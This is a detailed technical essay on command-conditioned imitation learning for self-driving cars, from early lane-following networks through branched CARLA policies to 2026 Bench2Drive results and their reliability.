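None of this makes the result misleading for the task Bojarski and colleagues set themselves. They conclude that the network learned "the entire task of lane and road following", and on a marked lane the image contains nearly all the necessary information. Trained on less than a hundred hours of data, the network steered on highways and residential roads, in sun and rain. LeCun and colleagues listed map building and path finding among the components that a complete system would still need, and Pomerleau had asked for a map from the beginning.

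The mistake was to expect the same approach to extend to city driving with more data and a larger network. The Nvidia paper lists robustness, ways to verify it, and better visualisation of the network's internal processing as further work, but not navigation. More data selected in the same way would not have helped, because the selection removed every example of a turn. Even a command input would have been useless with that dataset, because it contained no left turns to pair with the command "left".

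### Predicting the options

Xu and colleagues, who posted their paper in December 2016, kept the turns in their data. Their network predicted steering in 180 small bins, which closely resemble ALVINN's row of units. In training, they spread each label over neighbouring bins with a bell curve, much like ALVINN's hill of activation.

The larger advance was in the supply of data. Their network predicted how the car would move and left a separate controller to produce that motion in a particular vehicle, so it could learn from ordinary dashboard cameras in any make of car. They collected more than 10,000 hours of video and trained the network on roughly 220 of them, about three times what Nvidia had recorded.

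But they never used the network to drive, either on a road or in simulation. Their tests took the most probable action as the output, and a car driven that way could swing between two branches with nearly equal probabilities, as ALVINN did. The network also had no way to take directions, whereas the 1992 version of ALVINN used an arbitrator and a map to choose between the hills in its output.

### Faults that a command cannot fix

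The early systems also had faults unrelated to the destination, and a car given a command to turn left can still have all of them.

Earlier systems made the most progress on drift. Shifted images teach a network to return to the lane centre after a small displacement, but the synthetic views become less realistic as the shift grows. They also cover only errors of position and direction within the lane, so they do not teach a car what to do when it has come too close to a lorry. Codevilla and colleagues used a similar three-camera setup and still found the resulting policies too fragile.

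Narrow training data caused a different failure. Pomerleau noticed that on a highway, the size of the grass patch on the left predicted the correct steering for miles at a time. A network could lower its total error by relying on the grass, then fail on a bridge, where there was none. Longer recordings would not necessarily fix this, because bridges are rare and contribute little to the total error. Pomerleau got better results by adding artificial clutter to the edges of the training images, so that the network learned to ignore what appeared there. A network trained without snow also could not drive in it, because snow made the road look darker than its surroundings instead of lighter.

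Giving the network more past images can even make it drive worse. Steering changes slowly, so the current rate of turn predicts the next steering angle very well, and a network can work out that rate from a few successive images. LeCun and colleagues expected such a network to simply continue whatever turn it was already making, so the truck would drive in circles despite a very low error on recorded data. They therefore gave their network images from only one moment at a time.

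Finally, the networks in ALVINN, DAVE and DAVE-2 only steered. On an open lane, a person or a separate program can hold a steady speed while the network keeps the car straight. At the T-junction, the car has to slow down, stop for crossing traffic and pull away again. A network that outputs only a steering angle cannot do any of this, whatever command it receives.

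## How does conditional imitation learning work, and what did its first tests show?

Nvidia's engineers had removed every turn from their training data, but Codevilla and colleagues kept the turns in theirs and recorded where the driver meant to go. Their 2017 paper gives most of the details needed to rebuild the system, and Codevilla's 2019 doctoral thesis, *On Building End-to-End Driving Models Through Imitation Learning*, adds many of the missing settings.

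### Recording the driver's intention

A person drove a simulated car in CARLA's Town 1 with a steering wheel and pedals, watching the view from the car's central camera. Buttons on the wheel entered one of four commands:

- *continue*: follow the road (the default)
- *left*: turn left at the next intersection
- *straight*: go straight on at the next intersection
- *right*: turn right at the next intersection

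The driver pressed a button once the intended manoeuvre became clear. The "left" command was therefore active during the approach as well as the turn, so the network had to learn from the images when to start turning.

The driver kept below 60 km/h and tried to avoid cars and pedestrians, but ignored traffic lights and stop signs. The dataset contains two hours of driving, and according to Codevilla, all of it took place at noon in clear weather.

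The network receives the command as a one-hot vector, a list of four numbers in which a single 1 marks the active command. If "left" is second on the list, it becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). Numbering the commands from 1 to 4 would wrongly imply that some lie between others. According to the project page *imitation learning*, the dataset that accompanies the released code stores commands as numbers (2 for following the lane, 3 for left, 4 for right and 5 for straight), so anyone using it has to convert them to one-hot vectors first.

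### Two ways to give the network a command

Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks. Both contain an image module I, which turns the camera image i into a list of numbers, and a measurement module M, which does the same for the car's speed m.

The *command-input* network has a third module, C, for the command c. It joins the three lists end to end and passes the result to a control module A, which outputs the action:

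j = (I(i), M(m), C(c)),  action = A(j)

The first layer of A multiplies j by a table of weights. Because j consists of three lists, the product splits into three parts:

W₁ I(i) + W₂ M(m) + W₃ C(c) + constant

For a given command, the third part is a fixed set of numbers, regardless of the camera image. It can still have a large effect because the units in this layer output zero when their input is negative, so a fixed addition can switch whole groups of them on or off. But nothing in the training objective requires W₃ to be large. Codevilla and colleagues warn that if its values stay near zero, the command has practically no effect. This could happen because the image alone predicts the steering fairly well on most frames.

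The *branched* network has no command module. It has a separate control module, or branch, for each command, and the command works as a switch:

F(i, m, cᵏ) = Aᵏ(J(i, m))

Here J combines the image and speed information, cᵏ is the k-th command, and Aᵏ is its branch. The "left" branch trains only on frames that the driver labelled "left", so at the T-junction, the action that minimises its squared error is an average over left turns only. Training can't disable the switch between branches by shrinking its weights, because the switch has none.

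### One frame through the branched network

Suppose the car is approaching the T-junction and the active command is "left". The camera produces an 800-by-600-pixel image. Software cuts 171 rows off the top, which are mostly sky, and 45 off the bottom, then shrinks the rest to 200 by 88.

Eight convolutional layers process this image. The first uses filters of 5 by 5 pixels and the others use filters of 3 by 3, while the number of channels grows from 32 to 256. In the paper, the first, third and fifth layers halve the image size, but the layer table that Dosovitskiy and colleagues printed, and the thesis repeats, adds the seventh. With no padding at the edges, the table's version cannot process an image 88 pixels high, because only two rows remain for the last filter, which needs three. The paper's version leaves a grid of 16 by 2 with 256 channels, or 8,192 numbers, which two ordinary layers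 reduce to 512.

Meanwhile, three small layers turn the car's speed into 128 numbers. The network joins the two lists and compresses the 640 values into 512. The "left" branch passes these through two layers of 256 units and outputs two values, steering and acceleration.

Say that it outputs −0.4 for steering and 0.1 for acceleration, and that the expert's values were −0.5 and 0. The loss for this frame is

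(−0.4 + 0.5)² + λ (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 + 0.01λ

where λ sets the importance of acceleration relative to steering. The paper does not give its value, so a rebuilder has to choose one.

Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this error. *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention* (2020) describes a later network with one output head per command, in which the correction passes back only through the selected head and then into the shared layers. Training on our frame therefore changes the "left" branch and the shared layers, but not the other three branches. If the planner had sent the command to turn right, the network would have computed the same 512 numbers and sent them to the "right" branch.

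With these layer sizes, the network has about 6.8 million weights. Each of the four branches holds roughly 200,000 of them, or 3%, so the branches share nearly everything the network has learned about interpreting images.

### Balancing the commands

Driving logs contain far more open road than junctions. If 90% of the frames carried the command "continue" and the other three commands shared the rest equally, a random batch of 120 frames would contain about 108 "continue" frames and four for each of the others. Codevilla and colleagues filled every batch with equal numbers of frames for each command, which gives each branch 30. This changes the objective so that errors on left turns count as much in total as errors on open road, although left turns take up much less of the driving time.

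They trained the network with Adam, a standard method that adapts the step size for each weight. The thesis gives a starting learning rate of 0.0002, halved after every 50,000 batches, and 294,000 batches in total. The network was therefore shown about 35 million frames, counting repeats, or nearly 9 million per branch, from only two hours of driving. To limit memorisation, they used dropout, which meant randomly switching off half the units in the ordinary hidden layers and a fifth of those in the convolutional layers at each training step.

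### Teaching recovery with steering noise

The team recorded with three cameras, as Nvidia had for DAVE-2, and rotated the outer two 30 degrees to the sides. The steering labels for images from the outer cameras again had to be adjusted. Codevilla and colleagues say only that the adjustment was appropriate and give no formula. The released dataset includes the camera and angle for each image, so anyone rebuilding the system can try different adjustment rules.

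The cameras alone did not make the policy robust enough, so the team also disturbed the driver. While the person drove, software occasionally added a false steering signal that pushed the car off course, and the driver had to bring it back. The disturbance at time t was a triangular pulse:

noise(t) = σ γ max(0, 1 − |2(t − t₀)/τ − 1|)

Each pulse starts at t₀, lasts τ seconds (between 0.5 and 2) and peaks halfway through. Its direction σ is +1 or −1 at random, and its peak strength γ is 0.15 on the steering scale from −1 to 1. In each second, a pulse begins with probability 0.1.

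For example, a two-second noise pulse might push the steering to the right on a straight road. After half a second, the noise has reached 0.075. The driver hasn't reacted yet, so the car steers at +0.075 while the driver's signal is 0. At one and a half seconds, the noise has fallen back to 0.075 and the driver is correcting with −0.2, so the car receives the sum, −0.125.

The training label is the driver's signal alone, −0.2, without the added noise. The network therefore trains on images of a car that has drifted to the right, paired with the steering that brings it back. If the labels included the noise, the network would also learn to drift. The labels are imperfect because drivers need time to react. In the example that Codevilla and colleagues plot, the correction begins after about a second, so the frames before it show a car leaving its course while the driver has not yet responded.

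Injecting noise provides some of the benefit of DAgger without requiring the expert to label situations that a partly trained policy has got into. The expert only has to drive while the noise creates the situations. Only about 12 minutes of the two hours contained injected noise, partly because the driver found driving with it exhausting.

Finally, during training the software applied a random selection of changes to each image: adjusting contrast, brightness or tone, adding blur or noise, and blanking out small rectangles of about 1% of the image. It never shifted or rotated an image because, unlike the other changes, that would alter the correct steering.

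### The test in CARLA

The team trained all the networks in only Town 1 of CARLA's two towns. For each town, they chose 50 pairs of start and goal positions at least a kilometre apart. A route planner supplied the commands, and a drive succeeded if the car reached the goal within a time limit. Colliding or leaving the lane counted as an infraction.

| Network | Success, Town 1 | Success, Town 2 | Km per infraction, Town 1 | Km per infraction, Town 2 |
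|---|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | 26% | 5.76 | 0.89 |
| Vector to the goal | 24% | 30% | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| Command input | 78% | 52% | 3.97 | 1.30 |
| Branched | 88% | 64% | 2.34 | 1.18 |
| Branched, no steering noise | 56% | 22% | 1.31 | 0.54 |
| Branched, no image augmentation | 80% | 0% | 4.03 | 0.36 |
| Branched, fewer layers | 46% | 14% | 0.96 | 0.42 |

(For the network without a command in Town 2, the paper's text gives 24% where its table gives 26%. The difference is one drive in 50.)

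The command greatly improves the success rate. The branched network beats the network without a command by 68 percentage points in Town 1 and by 38 points in Town 2, with standard errors of about 7 and 9 points. A success rate p measured over n drives has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the squared standard error of the difference between two rates is the sum of their squared standard errors. The gaps are nine and four standard errors wide, so chance in the choice of 50 routes can't plausibly explain them.

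The second row shows that the form of the navigation input also matters. This network received an exact vector from the car to its destination at every moment, but did hardly better than the network that received no navigation input. It tended to leave the road to take a shortcut. Its architecture was the same as that of the command-input network, with the vector in place of the command, so the difference in results can be attributed to the input. Replacing the vector with a command raised success in Town 1 from 24% to 78%. A vector to the destination often points through buildings, and the network did not learn from two hours of driving to convert it into a series of turns.

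In Town 1, the car without a command drove farther between infractions, which seems to contradict the other results. Codevilla and colleagues call this comparison misleading because that car was free to take the simpler route at each intersection. It could get lost on a long, simple stretch of road and still add distance without an infraction. Distance between infractions is therefore a poor measure of driving skill unless the cars follow the same route.

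The same column does show how modest the 88% is. An infraction did not disqualify a drive, so a car could scrape a wall and still count as a success if it arrived on time. The routes were at least a kilometre long, so the 44 successful drives covered at least 44 km. At one infraction every 2.34 km, that distance would include about 19 collisions or lane departures. In Town 2, the branched car had roughly one infraction per route.

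The test also did not count running a red light as an infraction. The human driver had ignored traffic lights, so the networks had no examples of stopping for one. It is less clear how much other traffic the cars had to deal with. Codevilla and colleagues describe the environment as dynamic, but Wang and colleagues, who reused the dataset and the test for their 2019 paper on command augmentation, describe the 2017 setting as static.

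The remaining rows show what the other parts of the method contributed. Only 12 minutes of the data included steering noise, but without it success fell by 32 points in Town 1 and 42 in Town 2, about four standard errors or more each time. Without image augmentation, success fell by only 8 points in Town 1, which could be chance, but the car completed no drives in Town 2.

The augmentation result may be specific to this dataset. Two years later, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found augmentation less crucial than earlier work had suggested. They used ten hours of driving in several kinds of weather and a larger network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Artificial changes of brightness and contrast probably help most when all the recorded images show clear weather at noon.

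### The truck

The team repeated the main comparisons on an off-the-shelf, one-fifth-scale model truck with three webcams and a small onboard computer. They trained the networks on two hours of remote-controlled driving in a residential area, mostly in sunshine, and tested them under an overcast sky. They left speed out of the networks' inputs because the truck's speed estimates were too noisy, and used three commands instead of four because the remote control had only a three-way switch.

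The test route had 14 intersections. If the truck missed a turn, the team sent it around to try again. They counted the turn as missed only if the second try also failed, and a person then drove the truck through the intersection. A person also intervened if the truck hit something or stayed off the road for more than five seconds.

| Network | Missed turns | Interventions per run | Time (min:s) | Runs |
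|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branched | 0% | 0.67 | 2:19 | 3 |
| Command input | 11.1% | 2.33 | 4:13 | 3 |
| Branched, no steering noise | 24.4% | 8.67 | 4:39 | 3 |
| Branched, no image augmentation | 73% | 39 | 10:41 | 1 |

The network without augmentation had only one run because the team did not want to break the truck.

These percentages fit 15 turns per run, not 14. Five misses in 45 turns is 11.1%, eleven in 45 is 24.4%, and eleven in 15 is 73%. Perhaps the truck crossed one intersection twice.

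If that is right, the averages mean that over three runs the branched network needed two interventions and missed no turns. The command-input network needed seven, five of which would have been for missed turns. That leaves two for other reasons, the same number as for the branched network. Both networks seem to have kept the truck on the road equally well, but they differed in whether they took the turns. This fits the explanation that the command-input network sometimes gave the command too little weight, and it supports that explanation better than the simulator results do, because those do not separate missed turns from crashes.

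But there were only five misses, and if the two networks were equally likely to miss a turn, the command-input network would still make all five about 3% of the time. Even that figure depends on treating the 45 turns as independent, when they were three passes over the same 15.

Codevilla and colleagues also drove the truck in three places that looked very different from the training area. They report that it followed the lane and responded to commands, but they provide only videos, without counts.

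### Is branching really better?

The 2017 results are much stronger evidence for giving the network a command than for giving each command its own branch. In CARLA, the branched network's success rate was 10 percentage points higher than the command-input network's in Town 1 and 12 points higher in Town 2, differences of 1.3 and 1.2 standard errors. Across both towns, the branched network succeeded in 76 of 100 drives and the command-input network in 65, a difference of about 1.8 standard errors. Both networks drove the same routes, so results for each route might allow a sharper comparison, but the paper reports only totals. The command-input network drove further between infractions than the branched network, by about 70% in Town 1 and 10% in Town 2.

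These standard errors cover only the choice of routes. They leave out variation between training runs, which can matter just as much. When Codevilla and colleagues trained the same kind of policy several times in 2019, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the examples, its performance in new conditions varied considerably. The 2017 paper reports a single result for each design, so retraining either network could have widened or closed the 10-point gap.

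Many researchers adopted the branches anyway. Ishihara, Kanervisto and colleagues kept four of them in *Multi-task Learning with Attention for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2021), citing the 2017 comparison as their reason. Buhet, Wirbel and Perrotton kept them in *Conditional Vehicle Trajectories Prediction in CARLA Urban Environment*, for a network that predicts a path. They noted that a command attached to the last layers needs tuning to have the right influence.

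Later comparisons gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues (2019) retrained both designs and found a bigger gap than in 2017, with 73% against 56% in Town 1 and 54% against 32% in Town 2. In *Scaling Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Multi-View Attention Learning*, Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2023) went back to feeding the command in as an input, because they had seen no obvious difference between the two designs and the input was simpler to train. They give no figures for this, though the team that dropped the branches included Codevilla, the first author of the 2017 paper. Their network adds the command to the features of every image region before passing them to a *transformer*, a type of network in which each region's features can draw on those of all the others. The command is therefore present for most of the processing, whereas the 2017 command-input network received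 it only near the end.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in *SSIL*. With the better of their two image networks, branches reached a driving score of 44 in CARLA. A method like that of Xiao and colleagues reached 43, and the paper's own method, which brings in the command through several extra attention layers, reached 57. I would not attribute the score of 57 to the way the command enters the network.

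As Park and colleagues describe it, the attention step combines identical copies of one command vector, so it effectively adds the same numbers to every image region. The higher score may come from the additional layers around that step.

### Obeying commands without branches

Wang and colleagues also proposed a different kind of network. They wanted a single control module that takes the command as an ordinary input and still obeys it. Their solution was to model the driver's choice as a chain of probabilities. Let x stand for the processed image and speed, c for the command, a for the action and z for the 64 numbers that represent the rest of the driver's "mental state". The model has three parts:

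- p(z | x): which mental states are likely in this scene
- p(c | z, x): which command goes with that state
- p(a | c, z, x): which action follows from the command, the state and the scene

The log contains x, c and a, but nobody can record z. Training therefore uses a helper network, q(z | a, c, x), which guesses z after seeing what the driver did. The model and the helper train together to maximise

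E[log p(a | c, z, x)] + E[log p(c | z, x)] − KL(q(z | a, c, x) ‖ p(z | x))

where E is the average over the helper's guesses. The first term rewards predicting the action and the second rewards predicting the command. The third, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the helper's guess departs from what the scene alone would suggest. It limits how much hindsight z can contain. When the car drives, the helper is no longer needed. The software sets c to the desired command, draws z from p(z | x) and then draws an action.

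For this to work, the choice of turn has to be in c and not in z. Otherwise the car could sample a "right-turning" z while the command is "left", a combination that never appeared in training. The objective does not guarantee this separation. At a junction with two equally likely turns, storing the turn in z worsens the third term by log 2, but it also improves the second by log 2 because it makes the command perfectly predictable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the separation can be hard to achieve, but they found that ordinary training produced enough of it, judging by how the car drove.

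That evidence is good. Their model completed 88% of drives in Town 1 and 71% in Town 2, and averaged 6.80 km and 4.53 km between infractions. The branched network they retrained for comparison averaged 1.45 km and 0.93 km. The larger gain was thus in avoiding infractions, and following commands better may not fully explain it, since the new model also differed in how it represented everything else about the driver.

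While preparing this comparison, Wang and colleagues found that the released 2017 code contained hand-written rules that smoothed the turns and kept the car from stopping. With those rules, the branched network scored 84% and 61%, close to the published 88% and 64%. Without them, it scored 73% and 54%. The released model is the one from the CARLA paper, so the original experiments may not have used the same rules. Still, someone who rebuilds the network from the 2017 paper alone may well fall short of 88%.

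All these networks followed commands even when the commands were wrong. They left a straight road when commanded to turn, and drove into the barrier at a T-junction when commanded to stay in lane. Wang and colleagues therefore built a second version that distinguishes the command *issued* from the command *executed*. They copied frames from open roads and changed the issued command to a turn, but left the executed command as "stay in lane". They also copied frames from junctions and changed the issued command to "stay in lane", but left the executed command as the driver's actual turn. When they randomly altered 10% of the commands during test drives, this version succeeded in 83% of drives in Town 1 and 65% in Town 2, while none of the others exceeded 19%.

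### The limits of a branch for every command

The branched network needs a fixed list of commands because each command selects a branch. The command-input network can accept any set of numbers, such as a distance or a position. Adding "change to the left lane" to the branched network means adding a branch and recording examples for it. Combining commands multiplies the branches, so four directions and three driving styles would need twelve if each combination had its own.

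Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Buhet and colleagues chose branches partly because they considered them more scalable, whereas Wang and colleagues argue that branching does not scale to many commands and amounts to training a separate network for each. That comparison to separate networks is overstated for the 2017 design, in which the branches share almost 90% of the weights, so another branch adds little to the network's size. The limit is data, because a balanced batch of 120 frames would give each of twelve branches only ten, and the rarer combinations would repeat the same few recordings.

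Each branch also learns from only part of the road. The "left" branch trains on approaches to junctions where the driver was about to turn left. It never learns to drive along a street between junctions unless the driver pressed the button early. When the "continue" branch learns to pass a parked van, this does not directly improve the "left" branch's steering. The shared layers may help the "left" branch recognise the van, but it still has to learn how to respond from its own examples.

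In *Learning by cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained every branch on every frame. They first trained a teacher that drives from an exact overhead map of the lanes, lights and traffic, which only a simulator can provide. The teacher also has a branch for each of the four commands, so it can output four short paths for any situation. A second network, which sees only the camera image, learns to reproduce all four. At the T-junction, the teacher can therefore demonstrate both turns from the same position, where a human driver would demonstrate only one.

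However, the teacher learned its four responses by conditional imitation, so each of its branches was also trained only on frames with that branch's command. At a junction where the driver went right, the teacher's path for "left" is probably sound, because it has seen many similar left turns. But in the middle of a street, where there is nowhere to turn, its path for "left" is a guess, and the second network learns that guess as if it were correct.

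## Do command-conditioned policies generalise to new places and traffic?

A policy learns to connect the command "left" with a turn of the wheel on particular streets, in particular weather and traffic. Since 2017, researchers have changed the town, weather, amount of traffic and kinds of obstacle, and the effect on the policy depends heavily on which of these they change.

### The original CARLA benchmark

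The earliest results are dated, but they show the problem in a simple form. Dosovitskiy and colleagues set four tasks in CARLA: driving straight to a goal, reaching a goal one turn away, reaching any goal in an empty town, and doing the same among cars and pedestrians. They trained the policy in Town 1 in four kinds of weather and kept Town 2 and two more kinds of weather for testing. A drive succeeded if the car reached its goal in time, even if it hit something on the way.

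The 2017 conditional policy completed 83% of drives on the hardest task in its training conditions, but only 42% in a new town with new weather, even though routes in the new town were shorter, averaging 360 metres instead of 770. Success fell from 98% to 80% on straight routes, but from 89% to 48% on routes with one turn.

These percentages come from a 2019 paper by Codevilla and colleagues that introduced a successor, CILRS. On the same task, CILRS completed 92% of drives in training conditions and 90% in the new town and weather. Both figures are for the best of five training runs.

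CILRS still received a command and still learned by imitation, but nearly everything else changed:

- A 34-layer image network (ResNet-34) replaced the eight convolutional layers of 2017.
- The image network was not trained from scratch. It started from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
- An extra output predicted the car's current speed from the image alone.
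- The loss was absolute error instead of squared error.
- The demonstrations came from a program that knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian and stopped at red lights. By default, training used ten hours of its driving.

The rise from 42% to 90% therefore reflects all these changes together. New data alone would not have been enough. When Codevilla and colleagues trained the old eight-layer network on the new recordings, it did worse than the original policy, because it mainly learned to stand still at traffic lights.

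### NoCrash

Codevilla and colleagues built the *NoCrash* benchmark because one that ignores collisions can't reveal much about driving in traffic. In *NoCrash*, any collision above a fixed force ends the drive as a failure. Running a red light does not end a drive unless it leads to a crash. The car drives 25 routes in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. The table gives the percentage of successful drives, averaged over three runs of the benchmark.

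| Traffic | 2017 policy, training conditions | 2017 policy, new town and weather | CILRS, training conditions | CILRS, new town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 79 | 24 | 97 | 90 |
| Regular | 60 | 13 | 83 | 56 |
| Dense | 21 | 2 | 42 | 24 |

CILRS coped much better with a new town and weather than with dense traffic. On empty streets, the new town and weather lowered its success rate by 7 percentage points, whereas dense traffic lowered it by 55 points even in the town where it had trained. The two changes were about equally harmful to the 2017 policy, lowering its success rate by 55 and 58 points respectively.

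The 7-point loss makes CILRS look better at generalising than it is, though. In Town 2 in familiar weather, according to the same paper's appendix, it completed only 66% of drives on empty streets. It hit a stationary object in 21% of them, compared with 5% when the weather was new as well. Oddly, CILRS did better when both the town and the weather were new than when only the town was. Codevilla and colleagues note that earlier work had found the same without explaining it. Perhaps the sharp shadows of the familiar sunny weather fell differently in the new streets.

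Weighting the two results by the number of weather types gives about 74% for Town 2 as a whole. By this estimate, new scenery lowered CILRS's score by about 23 points, still less than half the drop from dense traffic.

Breaking the task into parts did not solve the traffic problem either. One system in the comparison predicted a few quantities that matter for driving and passed them to a conventional controller. In dense traffic, it matched CILRS at 42% in the training town but scored only 10% in the new town and weather.

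### Failures that a command does not cure

Suppose the car stops at the T-junction with the command "left" active and waits 30 seconds for a gap. At ten frames a second, the log gains 300 frames of the car standing still and then one of it pulling away. The command is "left" in all 301 frames, so it doesn't indicate when to pull away. A policy that receives the car's speed can match the expert on 300 of these frames with the rule "if the speed is zero, don't accelerate". When the policy drives and the car stops for any reason, that rule keeps it stopped. Codevilla and colleagues call this the *inertia problem*.

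The inertia problem is a case of *causal confusion*, a term from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine for when a policy learns to rely on something that accompanies the right action in the log but does not cause it. Here the policy relies on the car's own speed, which accompanies the decision to go, rather than on the gap in traffic that is the reason for it.

CILRS also predicts the car's speed from the image, so that the policy depends less on the measured speed. A clear road or a green light usually means that the car is moving, and the extra task encourages the image network to pick up such cues. Without speed prediction, success on empty streets in the new town and weather fell from 90% to 66%. In regular traffic the difference was only 2 points, and some cars still got stuck.

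Codevilla and colleagues trained CILRS on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and ten hours gave the best results in most conditions. On empty streets in the new town and weather, the success rate fell from 91% with ten hours of data to 55% with a hundred. Timeouts rose from 4% of drives to 42%, which accounts for almost all of the drop.

In Town 1, the training town, however, the policy trained on a hundred hours did about as well as the ten-hour policy on empty streets and slightly better in regular traffic (87% against 83%). It also ran fewer red lights there (27% against 47%), but more in the new town and weather (78% against 64%). The additional ninety hours all came from Town 1, so they seem to have improved the policy there at the expense of other places.

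Codevilla and colleagues blame this lack of variety. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, cast some doubt on that explanation with experiments on simulated robot arms. When they drew smaller and larger sets of demonstrations from the same distribution, for example 10,000 and 50,000 episodes, the policy trained on the larger set still did slightly worse. Making the network four times larger did not remove the effect. They suggest that an overfitted policy may stay closer to the recorded movements and so drift less.

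So a biased dataset cannot be the only reason that more data sometimes hurts. But the effect on the robot arms was small, while CILRS lost 36 points, mostly because cars did not arrive in time. The inertia problem remains the better explanation for that loss.

Retraining the same policy can also change how it fails. Of two CILRS policies that Codevilla and colleagues trained in the same way, one often ran into other vehicles, and the other tended to stop for no reason. Over twelve training runs, they measured a variation in success of up to 42% in dense traffic. Starting from ImageNet weights reduced the variation from 23% to 4% on empty streets, but only to 38% in dense traffic. Results from the best of five runs, such as the 92% and 90% above, do not show this variation.

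### A full-size car on city streets

Simulated towns leave out much of what makes a real street difficult. In *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (2019), Hawke, Shen and colleagues at the British company Wayve put a command-conditioned policy in a full-size car. They trained it on about 27 hours of driving, collected over six months from eight people who drove wherever they liked in a European city. The team added the commands (left, right or straight) afterwards, based on the route each driver had taken.

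Their unbranched network received the command as a one-hot vector at several stages, which they found more robust than feeding it in once. The image-processing part had learned from public datasets to estimate depth and label objects, and the team froze it before training the rest. The network produced a simple forecast of steering and speed over the next second.

One version also received *optical flow*, a measure of how each part of the image moves between frames. Like a speed input, optical flow can cause causal confusion because it reveals how the car is already moving. Hawke and colleagues therefore corrupted the flow with random noise about half the time during training, so that the network could use it without depending on it.

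The car drove two routes, each about a kilometre long, in both directions, with a safety driver who took over when it drove badly. In separate tests, it followed another car that stopped occasionally. The numbers of failed turns below are calculated from the published success rates.

| Input | Metres per intervention | Metres per intervention, lane following only | Failed turns | Correct stops behind the other car |
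|---|---|---|---|---|
| One camera | 222 | 372 | 12 of 62 | 69% |
| Three cameras | 306 | 659 | 12 of 59 | 65% |
| Three cameras and optical flow | 253 | 511 | 13 of 66 | 81% |

All three versions failed about one turn in five. Turns made up roughly a fifth of the distance but more than half of the interventions. Hawke and colleagues report that the one-camera car often drove straight past narrow side roads, and that side cameras mostly fixed this. The overall failure rate on turns stayed about the same, however, so the wider view may have replaced one kind of failed turn with another. Lane following was clearly better with the extra cameras. The improvement in stopping with optical flow is less certain, because a difference of 16 percentage points between samples of 40 and 36 attempts is only about 1.6 standard errors.

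Unlike in CARLA, the car drove better with more data. The one-camera version drove 154, 67 and 44 metres per intervention when trained on three quarters, half and a quarter of the recordings. But the team always removed the newest recordings first, so the smaller datasets were also further from the season of the test, and all versions drove better in conditions similar to those in the recordings. Networks trained from scratch on driving data alone drove only about 30 metres per intervention. They coped with shade but not with bright spring sunshine, which their winter recordings lacked.

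These tests show that conditional imitation could work outside a simulator, but they are weak evidence of generalisation to new places. Both routes were in the training city, and parts of them overlapped with the training data. The team picked grid-like streets because three commands can't describe more complicated junctions. The car the policy followed never exceeded 15 km/h. Even so, the policy did much worse on the road than in the company's own simulator, which is a reason to be careful with every CARLA result.

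### Bench2Drive in 2026

The CARLA simulator has become much harder since 2019, with construction sites, opened car doors and merging traffic. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen et al., 2025) mentions that a leading policy from CARLA's first public leaderboard scored 66.32 there and 0.58 on the second without retraining.

Their own policy, SimLingo, is a vision-language-action model that uses one front camera and won the 2024 CARLA challenge. In *SafeDriveVLA*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model on SimLingo's driving data and reached a driving score of 88.16 and a success rate of 68.64% on Bench2Drive. TFv6, which Nguyen and colleagues trained on demonstrations from their modified expert, has the highest score here. It uses cameras, a laser scanner and radar, and scores higher than all fifteen policies in the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues.

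Aghajanzadeh and colleagues independently reran eight of the released models on all 220 routes. Each cell shows the driving score followed by the success rate.

| Policy | Published | Run again |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 45.8 / 16% | 37.6 / 11% (corrected protocol) |
| VAD | 42.4 / 15% | 46.2 / 18% (corrected protocol) |
| Orion | 77.7 / 55% | 75.3 / 51% |
| SimLingo | 85.1 / 67% | 87.7 / 71% |
| SafeDriveVLA | 88.2 / 69% | – |
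| SparseDriveV2 | 89.2 / 70% | 87.2 / 70% |
| TFv6 | 95.2 / 87% | 94.5 / 86% |
| PDM-Lite (expert program) | 97.0 / 92% | 96.6 / 91% |

Repeat runs of the same model under the same protocol differed by up to 2.6 points in driving score. That is most of SafeDriveVLA's published lead over SimLingo, and SimLingo's success rate on its second run is higher than SafeDriveVLA's. The ranking of the policies that score between 85 and 90 is therefore uncertain. TFv6 is clearly ahead of them in both columns.

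### Are the test towns new?

Bench2Drive mostly tests policies in towns they have already seen in training. Its routes are spread over CARLA Towns 1 to 15, and SimLingo trained on Towns 1 to 10, 12 and 13. Nguyen and colleagues state that the benchmark's test towns also appear in training. A high score therefore means that a policy handles awkward situations on largely familiar streets. The 2019 tests in Town 2 were a stricter check of driving in new places, although their traffic was simpler.

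Nguyen and colleagues also tested how TFv6 drives in a town absent from its training data. They ran two versions on 20 routes through Town 13, each about 12 km long with roughly a hundred awkward situations. One version had trained on all towns, and the other had not trained on Town 13. They used a *normalised driving score*, which adjusts the penalty for infractions to the distance driven.

| Policy | Normalised driving score | Route completed |
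|---|---|---|
| TFv6, trained on Town 13 too | 14.65 | 72% |
| TFv6, Town 13 withheld | 4.04 | 40% |
| PDM-Lite | 58.50 | 83% |

The policy that scores 95 on Bench2Drive lost almost three quarters of its score in a town it had not trained on. Its infraction factor hardly changed (0.20 with the town in training and 0.22 without), so the score fell mainly because the policy completed less of the route.

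Even the version trained on data from the town achieved only a quarter of the expert program's score. Route length explains part of the contrast with Bench2Drive, whose routes are about 150 metres long. A policy that gets through each situation with probability 0.95 would complete 95% of routes with one situation, but only 0.6% of routes with a hundred.

### Faults in the Bench2Drive protocol

Part of a Bench2Drive score may come from the controller that turns the policy's planned path into steering, rather than from the policy itself. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller computes two steering angles, one towards a point on the policy's path and one towards the target point, the next location on the planned route. If the angle towards the target point is smaller, or if the car is far off its path, the controller uses that angle instead of the one based on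 the policy's path.

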